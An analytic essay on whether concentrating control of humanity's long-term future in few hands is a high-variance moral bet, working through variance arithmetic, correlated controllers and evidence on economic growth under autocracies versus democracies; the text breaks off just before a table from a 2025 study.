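# Concentrated control of the future as a high-variance moral bet

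## The argument that fewer controllers mean a riskier future

Political philosophers have long asked whether one ruler, a few or many should govern. A newer question is who should decide what humanity and its successors do with their resources over thousands or millions of years. Here, a controller is a person or group whose values help decide how that long-term future goes. Control is concentrated when there are only one or a few controllers, and broad when very many people share the decisions. One argument treats concentrated control as a gamble because it has a wider range of possible results than broad control, both better and worse.

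1. People's values differ greatly in moral quality. Some people, given the means, would bring about a far better future than others would.
2. With few controllers, the future follows the values of those few, so it can turn out extremely good or extremely bad.
3. With many controllers, their values blend and the future turns out middling.
4. The choice between concentrated and broad control is therefore a choice between a risky bet and a safer one. Whether the risky bet is worth taking depends on how value is spread over the possible outcomes and on the chooser's attitude to risk.

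The conclusion favours neither kind of control. Two people who accept premises 1 to 3 can still prefer different kinds if they disagree about how good the best outcomes are or how bad the worst are.

Premise 1 assumes some standard for ranking values, but it doesn't assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the simplest subjectivist view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Subjectivists can read the premise as saying that other people's values would lead to futures that differ greatly in how good they are by the subjectivists' own preferences. The rest of the argument stays the same, although people who use it may disagree about which futures are good.

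The idea that having fewer rulers widens the range of possible outcomes goes back at least to Plato's *Statesman*, in which a visitor from Elea divides monarchy, rule by the few and rule by the many into lawful and lawless forms. Monarchy is the best of the six when good laws bind it and the most oppressive when none do. Rule by the many is "able to do nothing great, either good or bad" (in Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation), because so many people hold small shares of power. It is therefore the worst of the lawful governments and the best of the lawless ones, with rule by the few in between in both cases. Choosing among them becomes a bet when nobody knows whether the ruler will keep to the law, and *Statesman* gives no advice for that case.

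The economist Bryan Caplan expressed the same intuition in a 2009 Econlib post. He wrote that democracies and dictatorships have the same average growth rate, but that growth varies more among dictatorships. In his account, a clever dictator who wants growth simply gets it and a sociopathic one ruins the country, while in democracies "mediocrity and compromise reign".

Plato and Caplan describe different mechanisms. In Plato's, people who each hold a little power can't get much done, whatever they want. Caplan's word "compromise" suggests blending, where the many do act, but on a mixture of what they want. Premise 3 relies on blending. A reader who accepts it only because committees are slow is relying on Plato's mechanism instead, which may not hold for a future society with better ways of coordinating.

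Caplan's remark is also only an analogy, since growth isn't moral value. A dictator can make an economy grow quickly and spend the proceeds on things that most moral views condemn. The evidence was thin even for growth. Caplan looked for a source, found that Raaj Sah's 1991 analysis of centralised societies contained no data, and settled on a 2002 paper by Almeida and Ferreira in which the variance of growth was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships. At the end of his post, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, he conceded that the Communist bloc's figures looked bogus but expected that correcting them would only strengthen the result. A reader, Andy McKenzie, asked in the comments whether the correction would also lower the dictatorships' average. It could, in which case the averages would not be equal, even if the claim about variance held.

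The argument leaves out some of the most familiar objections to concentrated control. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many controllers would be best, prompted by the worry that advanced AI could let a small group entrench its power permanently. It sets aside the objections that extreme concentration is unfair, that many routes to it, such as coups, are illegitimate, and that many of those routes favour bad people. It says that including these points would probably favour broader control. The objection about bad people can be included in the argument as a claim about the average outcome, but unfairness and illegitimacy mostly can't, because they concern how someone came to hold power and whether others had a say. A person could therefore find the bet favourable and still think that nobody has the right to make it on everyone else's behalf.

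### Measuring the bet

The usual scale for comparing the value of futures comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has value 0. A best feasible future has value 1. It is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it is extraordinarily good but not the best imaginable. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, and futures worse than extinction have negative values.

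Gambles define the values between extinction, at 0, and a best feasible future, at 1. A future has value 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This makes a high value harder to reach than it may seem. A peaceful, rich and happy world scores above 0.6 only if having it for certain is better than a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Many people would say it is, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this holds on most moral views, and much of the case for taking risks with the future depends on that doubt.

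The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that half of all people, if put in charge, would bring about a future worth 0.8 and the other half a future worth 0. If one person chosen at random is in control, the expected value is 0.4. If two people chosen at random each control half of the resources, and their results add up, the total has a one in four chance of being 0.8, a one in two chance of being 0.4 and a one in four chance of being 0, so the expected value is still 0.4.

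Variance measures how far the outcomes spread around that average. It is the probability-weighted mean of their squared distances from the average. The variance is 0.16 with one controller and 0.08 with two. If everyone holds an equal share, the outcome is certain to be 0.4 and the variance is 0. Going from two controllers to one is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes extreme outcomes more likely but leaves the average the same. In its purest form, the high-variance argument is that concentrating control produces a mean-preserving spread.

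In a fat-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth or city size, rare extreme cases account for a large part of the total. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, 99 of them worth 0.01 and one worth 1. The expected value is about 0.02, twice the value of the typical future, because the one exceptional case contributes about half of it. But comparing the two kinds of control by their expected values assumes that those values exist. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution with no defined expected value, like the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of repeated draws never settles down. On moral views that simply add up value and are neutral about risk, no option would then be better than any other.

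The remaining concepts describe how value grows as some input grows, such as the share of resources in the hands of people with good values. The relation is concave if each further unit adds less than the one before, and convex if each adds more. Compare a certain half share with a coin flip between everything and nothing:

| How value depends on the share | Value of a certain half share | Expected value of the coin flip |
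|---|---|---|
| Concave (square root of the share) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Linear (equal to the share) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Convex (square of the share) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the value of the future is a concave function of the share of control held by people with good values, a guaranteed share is better than a coin flip with the same expected share, and if the function is convex, the flip is better. One reason to expect concavity is moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better according to each party's moral views, because people with good values might get much of what they want by trading with only a small share.

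The claim that variance is bad in itself conflicts with how the 0-to-1 scale is defined. The scale is based on gambles, so a guaranteed 0.4 and a coin flip between 0 and 0.8 are equally good by definition. The number people give a decent future already reflects any reluctance to risk it. Aversion to variance can therefore matter only if value is a concave function of something else, such as resources or power, or if the chooser rejects expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice on which the scale depends.

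### Three separate questions

The phrase "high-variance bet" conflates three claims, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another. Suppose broad control is certain to produce a future worth 0.3. If concentrated control gives an even chance of 0 or 0.6, it increases the spread of outcomes but leaves the average at 0.3. If it gives an 80% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of 0.6, it increases the spread and also lowers the average to 0.12. Both are high-variance bets, but on this scale only the second is clearly a bad one.

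Whether concentration raises variance depends on how alike the controllers are. The two-controller example drew them independently. *The value of moral diversity* makes a similar assumption, treating controllers as if they differed as much as randomly chosen living humans, but its author warns that people who seize power together will often be a close-knit group from the same background. Ten such people may produce almost as wide a range of outcomes as one would. A wide range of outcomes under autocrats also does not prove that the rulers' values produced it. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, lists rival explanations for the spread in growth rates. The difference between good and bad leaders might matter more under autocracy, the difference between good and bad autocratic systems might matter more, or democracies might be better at cushioning non-political shocks. Only the first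 explanation directly supports premise 2.

Caplan's version of the argument looks weakest on the average outcome, as distinct from the variance. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) accept that growth varies more across autocracies, a pattern they call the "autocratic gamble", but they read the balance of recent evidence as showing that countries grow faster after they democratise. For the long-term future, the worry is about who ends up in control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* accepts premise 1, citing "massive variance in how kind humans are", but adds that people willing to seize power are more likely to have dark personality traits. If so, a controller who took power by force would, on average, have a worse character than someone chosen at random from the general population.

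Even without such selection, the number of controllers can affect the expected value of the future. In a toy model from *The value of moral diversity*, one person in 10,000 has excellent values, one in 10,000 has strong values that compete for the same resources, and the rest care little about what happens in distant space. A handful of controllers will probably include nobody with excellent values, so adding people raises the expected value. Once there are enough controllers to expect at least one person of either rare kind, adding more only reduces the variance.

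People who trust their own values might object that they wouldn't be drawing a controller at random, because they would try to become one. *Convergence and Compromise* finds that trying would achieve little. Suppose people's values would never converge, however long they reflected, and someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power multiplies it a hundredfold. By the essay's figures, the future would still have only about a millionth of the value it would have if that person held all the power. The essay recommends acting mainly on the assumption that values would converge under good conditions, because in that case there is more to gain from improving the future for everyone.

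For a given average, whether variance is good or bad depends on the shape of the payoff curve. The economist Robin Hanson, starting from Caplan's post, argued in the Overcoming Bias post *Are Dictators The Future?* that the curve is convex. Growth compounds, so the fastest-growing countries eventually become far richer than the rest. Two countries that both grow at 3% a year are each about 19 times richer after a century. If one grows at 1% and the other at 5%, the average growth rate is the same, but they end up about 3 and 131 times richer, an average of 67. Hanson concluded that dictatorships, whose growth varies more, would come to hold most of the world's wealth. In a second post, *Revised Growth Claim*, he held that the more variable set of countries would dominate regardless of what caused the variance. This is a forecast about which countries end up rich, and Hanson allowed that in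 the short run playing safe suits citizens, who tend to dislike risk.

Moral theories disagree about how the value of the future grows with the resources put to good use. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to those resources, while on a bounded view it has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill set out two options to show how much this disagreement matters. A safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of a "common-sense utopia" (a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or beyond it) and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The second option resembles what proponents of the high-variance argument expect from concentrated control, though neither option describes a form of government. The table combines these odds with the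 essay's illustrative values for three moral views, counting the near-best future as 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future.

| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of worst feasible future | Expected value, safety-focused | Expected value, upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

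The upside-focused option has the larger variance on all three views, but it is the better option only on the linear view. On the view with no lower bound, a one in ten chance of dystopia outweighs everything else in the comparison.

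## Why dividing control narrows the range of outcomes

Sah (1991), *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, where Caplan looked for data on dictatorships, contains a theoretical argument instead. It describes a society whose political leaders, planners and senior officials share authority over policy. All of them are fallible, some more than others, and nobody can tell much about their relative abilities before they take office. Sah calls a society more centralised if it has fewer of these people.

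He compares them to investment managers who each handle an equal part of a fund and act independently. For simplicity, he assumes that the fund picks its managers at random from a pool and that there are no economies of scale, so replacing one manager with two equally able ones who each handle half the money doesn't change the odds of any total return. The fund's average future wealth is then the same however many managers it has, but its wealth is more volatile when it has few, because a single manager's skill or incompetence affects all of the money, while that of one manager among a hundred affects only a hundredth of it.

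The difference in volatility grows with the differences in ability, and it is largest between an absolute dictatorship and a system that spreads authority widely. Sah gives Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Park Chung Hee in South Korea as examples of lucky draws, and Idi Amin in Uganda as an unlucky one. The equal average performance of centralised and decentralised societies follows from his assumptions, and he did not claim that it holds in reality. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, later tested the claim about volatility on growth data.

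Sah's rulers differ in ability, whereas the high-variance argument is about controllers who differ in values. The same arithmetic applies to both, because it requires only a quantity that varies from person to person and averages out over a group.

### Correlated values

Suppose n controllers hold equal shares of the world's resources. Let σ² be the variance of the value of the future if one of them, drawn at random, held everything. If the controllers' results add up, the value of the future is the average of what each would have achieved with sole control.

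The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Independent controllers have covariances of zero, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

variance = σ²/n.

This is why the variance in the earlier example fell from 0.16 with one controller to 0.08 with two. Now suppose that any two controllers' values have a correlation of ρ. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs then contributes a covariance of ρσ², and the result is

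variance = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Correlation therefore keeps the variance from falling below ρσ², however many controllers there are. The table shows the variance as a fraction of its value with one controller.

| Controllers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
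| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.5005 | 0.9001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a million controllers reduce the variance by only a tenth, and ten controllers achieve nearly all of that reduction.

The correlation needn't be the same for every pair. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates among AI models, derives the same formula and notes that ρ can be the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose a million people form two equal blocs, with identical values within each bloc and independent values between them. The average correlation is almost exactly 0.5, so dividing control among all million narrows the range of outcomes no more than dividing it between two people with independent values.

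In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) applies the formula to panels of judges and converts it into an effective number of independent members, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging still reduces the random variation from one judgment to the next to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel is more consistent than one member but almost as biased. However large the panel, its effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already found that such upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

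For controllers, ρ depends on how the group came together. If a group of friends or officers from one circle takes power, chance determines first which circle they come from and then which of its members they are. In that case, ρ is the share of the total variance in values that lies between circles. If circles differ a lot and members of the same circle hardly differ, ρ is close to 1 and the group counts as roughly one controller. The formula doesn't determine how large ρ is. Arbuzov concedes that he has no estimate of it from a real panel, and moral values are harder to score than the applications and papers that his panels judge.

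Correlation between people's values can also limit how much broad control reduces variance. In the earlier example, giving everyone control produced a certain outcome of 0.4 only because exactly half of all people were assumed to have good values. Suppose instead that the share is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters, depending on which culture prevails when the decisions are made. One randomly chosen controller still has an even chance of producing 0.8 or 0. If everyone shares control, the future is worth either 0.2 or 0.6, with a variance of 0.04. That is a quarter of the variance under one controller, the same reduction that would come from dividing control among four people whose values were independent.

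Dividing control would not protect against a moral error that people in every culture shared. Such an error would make the average outcome worse by the same amount whether one person or a billion held control, and it would add nothing to the variance.

The variance also depends on how equally control is divided. With independent controllers who hold unequal shares, it is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. If one person holds half of the resources and a million others divide the rest equally, the variance is about a quarter of σ², the same as with four equal controllers.

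### Leaders who appoint their successors

Sah's argument takes a set of rulers as given. In *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1991) consider what happens when rulers choose their successors. In their model, the boss of an organisation appoints both the next boss and all the subordinates. Managers are either good or bad at choosing people. A good boss picks a good manager with probability q1, and a bad boss does so with a lower probability, q2. An economy is more centralised if more of its managers work in large organisations, because fewer bosses then make all the appointments.

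If q1 = 0.8 and q2 = 0.4, then after many generations the chance z that a boss is good settles at the value that stays the same from one generation to the next. That value satisfies z = 0.8z + 0.4(1 − z), so z = 2/3.

In the decentralised case, two bosses each name only their own successor. Their choices are independent, so the chance that both new managers are bad is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.111. In the centralised case, one boss chooses both managers. A good boss picks two bad managers with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a bad boss does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Weighted by the chances of having a good or a bad boss, the overall probability that both managers are bad is about 0.147.

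| Good managers | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.373 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| Average number | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Variance | 0.444 | 0.516 |

Sah and Stiglitz proved that the variance rises with centralisation for economies of any size. They proved the stronger claim, that centralisation produces a mean-preserving spread, only for two managers. They thought it likely to hold in general, since centralisation raises both the chance that all managers are good and the chance that all are bad, whatever the size of the economy. Whether the spread raises or lowers output depends on whether additional good managers bring increasing or diminishing returns.

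Their variance formula is the one for correlated controllers, with ρ = (q1 − q2)². Two people appointed by the same boss are alike because both appointments depend on that boss's judgment. In the example ρ is 0.16, which is why 0.516 is 1.16 times 0.444. The floor applies here too, so a million managers appointed by one such boss diversify only about as well as six appointed by different bosses. If q1 were 0.95 and q2 were 0.05, so that leaders nearly always picked people like themselves, the million would diversify only about as well as 1.2. A government with many office-holders can therefore have nearly as wide a range of outcomes as one-person rule if one person chose them all.

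Control here is divided over time, among successive bosses. Even a bad boss names a good successor four times in ten, so bad periods end. If a ruler's decisions permanently settled the long-term future, no successor could correct them.

Members of a group can also become more alike without a single boss. Arbuzov simulated teams of twelve, with two types of people, that chose replacements by averaging members' ratings of applicants. When members had no preference for their own type, 14.6% of teams had a split of at least 75 to 25 after forty replacements. With a strong preference, 64.8% did, although neither type had an advantage overall. A hiring panel with equal numbers of both types removed the pull towards either type. So a group of controllers that starts out diverse may not stay that way if it chooses its own members.

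### Choosing a few rulers carefully

Sah's assumption that rulers are selected at random is the easiest to dispute, and he sets out the case against it himself. When more depends on each ruler, a society has more reason to choose them carefully, so a centralised society should end up with better ones. The Chinese imperial bureaucracy worked on this principle for about two thousand years, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations in person. Britain rigorously selected small civil services and gave them full power to govern its colonies.

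Successfully selecting a controller for good values would change the bet considerably. In the earlier example of futures worth 0.8 or 0, suppose an examination picked someone with good values 80% of the time. One controller chosen this way would give a much higher average than two random controllers (0.64 compared with 0.4), with slightly more variance (about 0.10 compared with 0.08).

Sah preferred merit selection to bribery and nepotism but doubted that it could do so much. Once people understand an examination, more of those who pass do so because they paid for coaching. His more important objection was that selection systems change more slowly than the qualities a society needs from its rulers, and nobody can fully foresee what those qualities will be. A larger group of rulers is more likely to include some who have them.

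Both doubts seem stronger for values than for ability. An examiner can eventually compare officials' scores with how well they governed, but people who disagree about morality will also disagree about which candidates have good values. Candidates who want power have a strong incentive to give the answers they think the examiners want. And if the examiners have the wrong idea of good values, the people they choose will tend to share the mistake, which brings back the problem of correlation. Selection can also favor the wrong people, since those willing to seize power may have worse characters than average.

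### Controllers who influence one another

Sah's investment managers act independently, but people who govern together talk to each other. He notes in the same paper that people who interpret data together tend to adjust their own readings to match the group's, even when they gain nothing by conforming. Discussion can therefore raise the correlation among controllers who began with different views.

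Social psychologists have a stronger version of this worry, called group shift. Members of a group move towards the opinion of its dominant person, who often starts with a strong view. They may then go further in the same direction to show that they belong. If this is right, a committee could be more extreme than its average member would be alone.

Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2010) tested the rival theories on actual fund managers. *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?* compared teams with single managers in several thousand US equity funds. Teams' investment styles stayed closer to the average for their type of fund, their portfolios were less concentrated in particular industries, and they were less likely to have extremely good or bad results. All these differences were greater for larger teams, as Sah's reasoning predicts. Team-managed funds also did slightly worse on average, according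 to a footnote in the paper.

Bär and colleagues review decades of laboratory experiments, most of which found instead that groups made more extreme decisions than individuals, sometimes riskier and sometimes more cautious. They suspect that groups behave differently when decisions are complex and real money is at stake. That may well be true of fund managers, whose pay depends on measurable returns, but controllers deciding what the future should be like would get no comparable feedback. Some of the experiments also found shifts in opinions that involved no risk, and such opinions are closer to moral judgments than choosing shares is. The fund study is good evidence that dividing control can work as Sah described, but weaker evidence that it would when people disagree about values.

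Another difficulty is that a powerful person may choose to be cautious. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira) found that stock returns vary more in firms whose chief executives have more power over the board and other top executives. But *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for takeovers. When buyers announced a deal, those with powerful chief executives had less varied returns, and in particular fewer very good ones. Gong and colleagues' explanation is that a conspicuous failure hurts an executive more than a success helps, so powerful executives use their discretion to avoid risky deals. A controller whom nobody can dismiss would not face that penalty, so the finding applies best to rulers who still answer to someone.

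### When shares don't simply add up

The third assumption is that each controller has a separate effect and that the total is the sum of these effects. Advocates of central planning denied this, and Sah quotes Lenin's hope that society would become "a single office and a single factory". If one authority can coordinate everything, concentrating control raises the average as well as the variance. Sah answers that coordination depends on fallible communication and causes delays while some decisions wait for others. He adds that, even where there are economies of scale, one very bad ruler can leave a society too damaged to recover for a long time.

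Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, simulated a case in which errors spread. Numbered agents stand in random order on a line and have to sort themselves. In the centralised version, each agent reports its number to a coordinator, who assigns the places. In the decentralised version, random pairs of neighbours compare numbers and swap if they are out of order. Agents sometimes report a wrong number. Under the coordinator, an agent who does so takes the place of another, who then has to take a third agent's place, and so on, while a mistake between neighbours does only local damage. The centralised version was much faster, but its results had a higher variance and a lower average. Veetil's agents all want the same ordering, so the simulation doesn't cover conflicting values. It does show that centralised and decentralised control can produce different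 average results when one person's error affects what others achieve.

Dividing control can increase variance, rather than reduce it, when a group makes yes-or-no decisions. Arbuzov simulated firms that put applicants through two panels of eight people, then left the final choice to either a third panel or one executive. He measured how much one group's share of the hires varied from firm to firm. When biases within each panel were independent, the spread was 13.9 percentage points under an executive and 8.4 under a third panel. When they were correlated at 0.8, it was 15.0 under an executive and 17.5 under a third panel. A like-minded panel has nearly as much bias as one person but much less random error, so it applies its bias more consistently. By the same reasoning, a close-knit group of controllers might produce a wider range of futures than a single erratic ruler, because the group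 would be better at getting what it wanted.

Majority voting departs further from averaging. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which either all voters copy one shared vote, with a fixed probability, or they all vote independently. The correlation between votes, ρ, caps the effective number of voters at 1/ρ, but the majority's verdict still becomes increasingly sensitive to small changes in how individuals lean as the electorate grows. The cap limits how far averaging can reduce variance, but it isn't enough on its own to predict what a majority would decide.

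## Whether economic growth varies more under autocrats

Economists have mainly used data on countries' growth in income per person to test whether concentrated power widens the range of outcomes. Early studies compared the average growth of democracies and autocracies and found no robust difference. In *Political regime type and variation in economic growth rates*, Weede (1996) suggested that the difference might lie in the variance rather than the average. He reasoned that democracies all constrain their rulers in similar ways, whereas the constraints on autocrats are usually weak and differ from country to country, which leaves more room for a ruler's personal inclinations. He found "some evidence" in data for 1960 to 1987 that growth did vary more among autocracies.

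Six years later, Almeida and Ferreira tested Sah's conjecture and found that growth varied more under autocracy in two senses. Growth differed more from one autocracy to another, and it was less steady within each. The high-variance argument depends on the first finding, because a country whose growth fluctuates from year to year under every ruler may still have much the same long-run outcome whoever rules it.

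Easterly measured both kinds of variation in 65 autocracies and 21 democracies from 1960 to 2008. The table gives standard deviations (the square root of the variance) in percentage points of annual growth.

| Variation in growth | Democracies | Autocracies | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between countries' long-run averages | 0.76 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| From year to year within a country | 2.56 | 5.37 | 4.4 |

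Both ratios are close to 4.5, the figure that Caplan gave in his blog post and credited to Almeida and Ferreira.

The size of the ratio depends on which countries count as democracies. Easterly used Polity scores, which run from −10 for the most autocratic countries to 10 for the most democratic, and counted only countries above 7.5 as democracies because that cutoff made the contrast strongest. Most of the fall in variance occurs between 8 and 10. This fits Sah's arithmetic rather badly, since variance should fall most when a lone ruler first has to share power with a few others. But Polity scores don't measure how many people share control, so the mismatch could have other causes.

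The pattern holds over a much longer period. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used data on 184 countries going back to 1789 and found that growth varied more among autocracies in both the short and the long term. Of the earlier studies he reviews, one found much fatter tails in the growth rates of autocracies. Another listed "growth miracles" and "growth disasters" for 1950 to 1990, and autocracies dominated both lists.

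### Whether leaders cause the spread

The usual explanation, which Knutsen quotes from Francis Fukuyama, is that autocracies might do well if Lee Kuan Yew ran them all, but a Mobutu or a Marcos runs them just as often. This is premise 2 of the high-variance argument applied to growth. The statistics above don't establish it, and according to *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, the research on variance has not explained why some autocracies grow fast while others collapse.

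Leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, so a simple comparison of growth before and after a change of leader is weak evidence of the leader's effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough growth data on either side. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth changed, in either direction, by more than it normally does in the same country.

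Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages would have a standard deviation of roughly 3.8 points. Around the deaths, the variance of this difference was 31% higher, for a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If leaders account for the excess, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth. Jones and Olken ran the same test on dates five or six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual.

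Among autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Autocrats' effect was strongest where they ruled without political parties or a legislature. China's economy, for example, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death, as his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the insurgents.

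"Leader quality" means whatever a leader contributes to growth, which could be competence, values or a sincerely held but mistaken economic theory. The study therefore supports the claim that an unconstrained leader can change a country's growth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the leader's values.

Easterly accepts that leaders have some effect on growth but denies that this effect explains why growth varies more under autocracy. If it did, growth should differ greatly between autocrats and be fairly steady during each one's rule. He checked this with Jones and Olken's list of leaders, for 107 countries between 1952 and 1999. A few years of volatile growth can give a leader a high or low average by luck, so he also simulated how much the averages would differ if leaders had no effect. The figures are again standard deviations in percentage points.

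| Variation in growth | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Between leaders' averages | 2.72 | 3.29 |
| Between leaders' averages, simulated with no leader effects | 2.47 | 2.94 |
| From year to year within leaders' terms | 2.47 | 5.11 |

Average growth rates vary only a little more from one autocrat to another than they would by chance. The big difference between the two columns is in the last row, where the same person is in charge throughout. One of Easterly's checks, using a smaller sample with complete data for every year, reversed the result, with leaders explaining 59% of the variance under autocracy and 54% under democracy. A second list of leaders showed no such reversal.

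Easterly also tested the rival explanations. Differences between countries account for only about a tenth of the variance among autocracies, whereas they should account for most of it if some autocratic systems were better than others. Of the three explanations, the idea that democracies are better at cushioning shocks fits the pattern best. But countries with civil wars, small populations, heavy dependence on commodity exports or unreliable statistics also have volatile growth, and many of them are autocracies. Democracy was still a statistically significant predictor of steadier growth when the calculation included only civil war, population and commodity exports, but not when it included a full set of such factors. Easterly concluded that the data can't separate these causes, so autocracy itself may contribute little to the spread.

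In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's contribution to growth, using a method economists use to estimate how much teachers improve their pupils' test scores. They took a country's growth under a leader, removed the growth shared across its region each year, and subtracted part of the country's average growth under its other leaders. They then shrank the result towards zero, by more if the leader's term was short or the country's growth was erratic. After these steps, an extra percentage point of average growth during a leader's term raised that leader's estimated contribution by only 0.17 percentage points.

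Of the 646 leaders with at least three years in office and complete data, only 44 had a contribution to growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, and Lee Kuan Yew and Park Chung Hee were also on the list. Deng Xiaoping was not, because China's growth was erratic and also high under most of its other leaders. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the 646 and 36% of the 44, so autocrats were no more likely to be among the 44.

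The two sides of this dispute have closer estimates than it first appears. Easterly and Pennings put the standard deviation of leaders' true contributions at 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in democracies, a difference that is not statistically significant. Jones and Olken estimated 1.5 for all leaders. Even Easterly's earlier table gives similar standard deviations, roughly 1.5 points for autocrats and 1.1 for democratic leaders, after subtracting the simulated variance from the actual variance.

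Easterly and Pennings estimate that random year-to-year variation in growth has a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points in autocracies and 2.6 in democracies. On these estimates, differences between leaders account for about 7% of the variance in annual growth among autocracies, and for only about 4% of the extra variance that autocracies have compared with democracies. Most of the spread in growth rates therefore comes from something other than differences between rulers.

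But luck averages out over time, while a leader's contribution may not. If the shocks of different years are independent, the standard deviation of their effect on average growth is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. In an autocracy it is 2.2 percentage points over five years, 1.35 over about fourteen years (the same as for the leader's own contribution) and 0.5 over a century. Easterly's objection is strong for the autocrats in Jones and Olken's data, whose terms averaged about seven years, but it would be much weaker for a ruler whose influence never ended.

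This assumes that a leader's contribution stays constant, which Easterly had found a reason to doubt. Countries that grew unusually fast or slowly in the five years after a leader's death kept only 35% of the difference over the next five. He took this to mean that a new leader's effect fades quickly. But on his later estimates with Pennings, most of the original difference was luck, so only about a third of it would be expected to remain even if the new leader stayed in office and contributed the same amount throughout.

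### Whether the good extremes match the bad ones

Growth could vary more under autocrats because of more successes, more failures or both. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined successes and failures separately, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They found that autocrats whose countries grew faster than average were no more common than chance would predict, but those whose countries grew more slowly than average were significantly more common.

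Rizio and Skali then compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Under the apparently successful autocrats, growth in the first five or ten years was not significantly different from before, so they seem to have inherited high growth rather than caused it. Under the unsuccessful ones, growth was significantly lower than before. If this is right, giving one person control of an economy mainly raises the risk of a bad result.

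Other evidence on the asymmetry is mixed. The list of 44 leaders with measurable contributions contains 26 good and 18 bad, the opposite of what Rizio and Skali's result suggests. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Easterly and Pennings compare leaders with others from the same country and treat a long run of bad rulers as a feature of the country's institutions, so a country that was always badly governed could have no leader who looked especially bad.

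The leader deaths that Jones and Olken studied can't show whether good and bad rulers balance out. Growth changed by almost exactly zero on average when leaders died, but the average change would also be about zero if most autocrats were harmful, because a typical death would replace one harmful autocrat with another.

Easterly's count of extreme cases among developing countries is more suggestive. Between 1960 and 2008, 9 of 89 autocracies had average growth above 4% a year, and 10 had average growth below −0.5%. He chose the lower threshold to make these two counts nearly equal, so their similarity isn't evidence of anything. Of 13 democracies, one grew faster than 4%, which is about the same rate as among autocracies, but none fell below −0.5%. With so few democracies, a single failure would have removed most of the difference.

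In the newest study, *The Personalist Penalty* (2025), Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu distinguish personalist autocracies, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, such as Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party. They report the following averages for 176 countries between 1961 and 2010.

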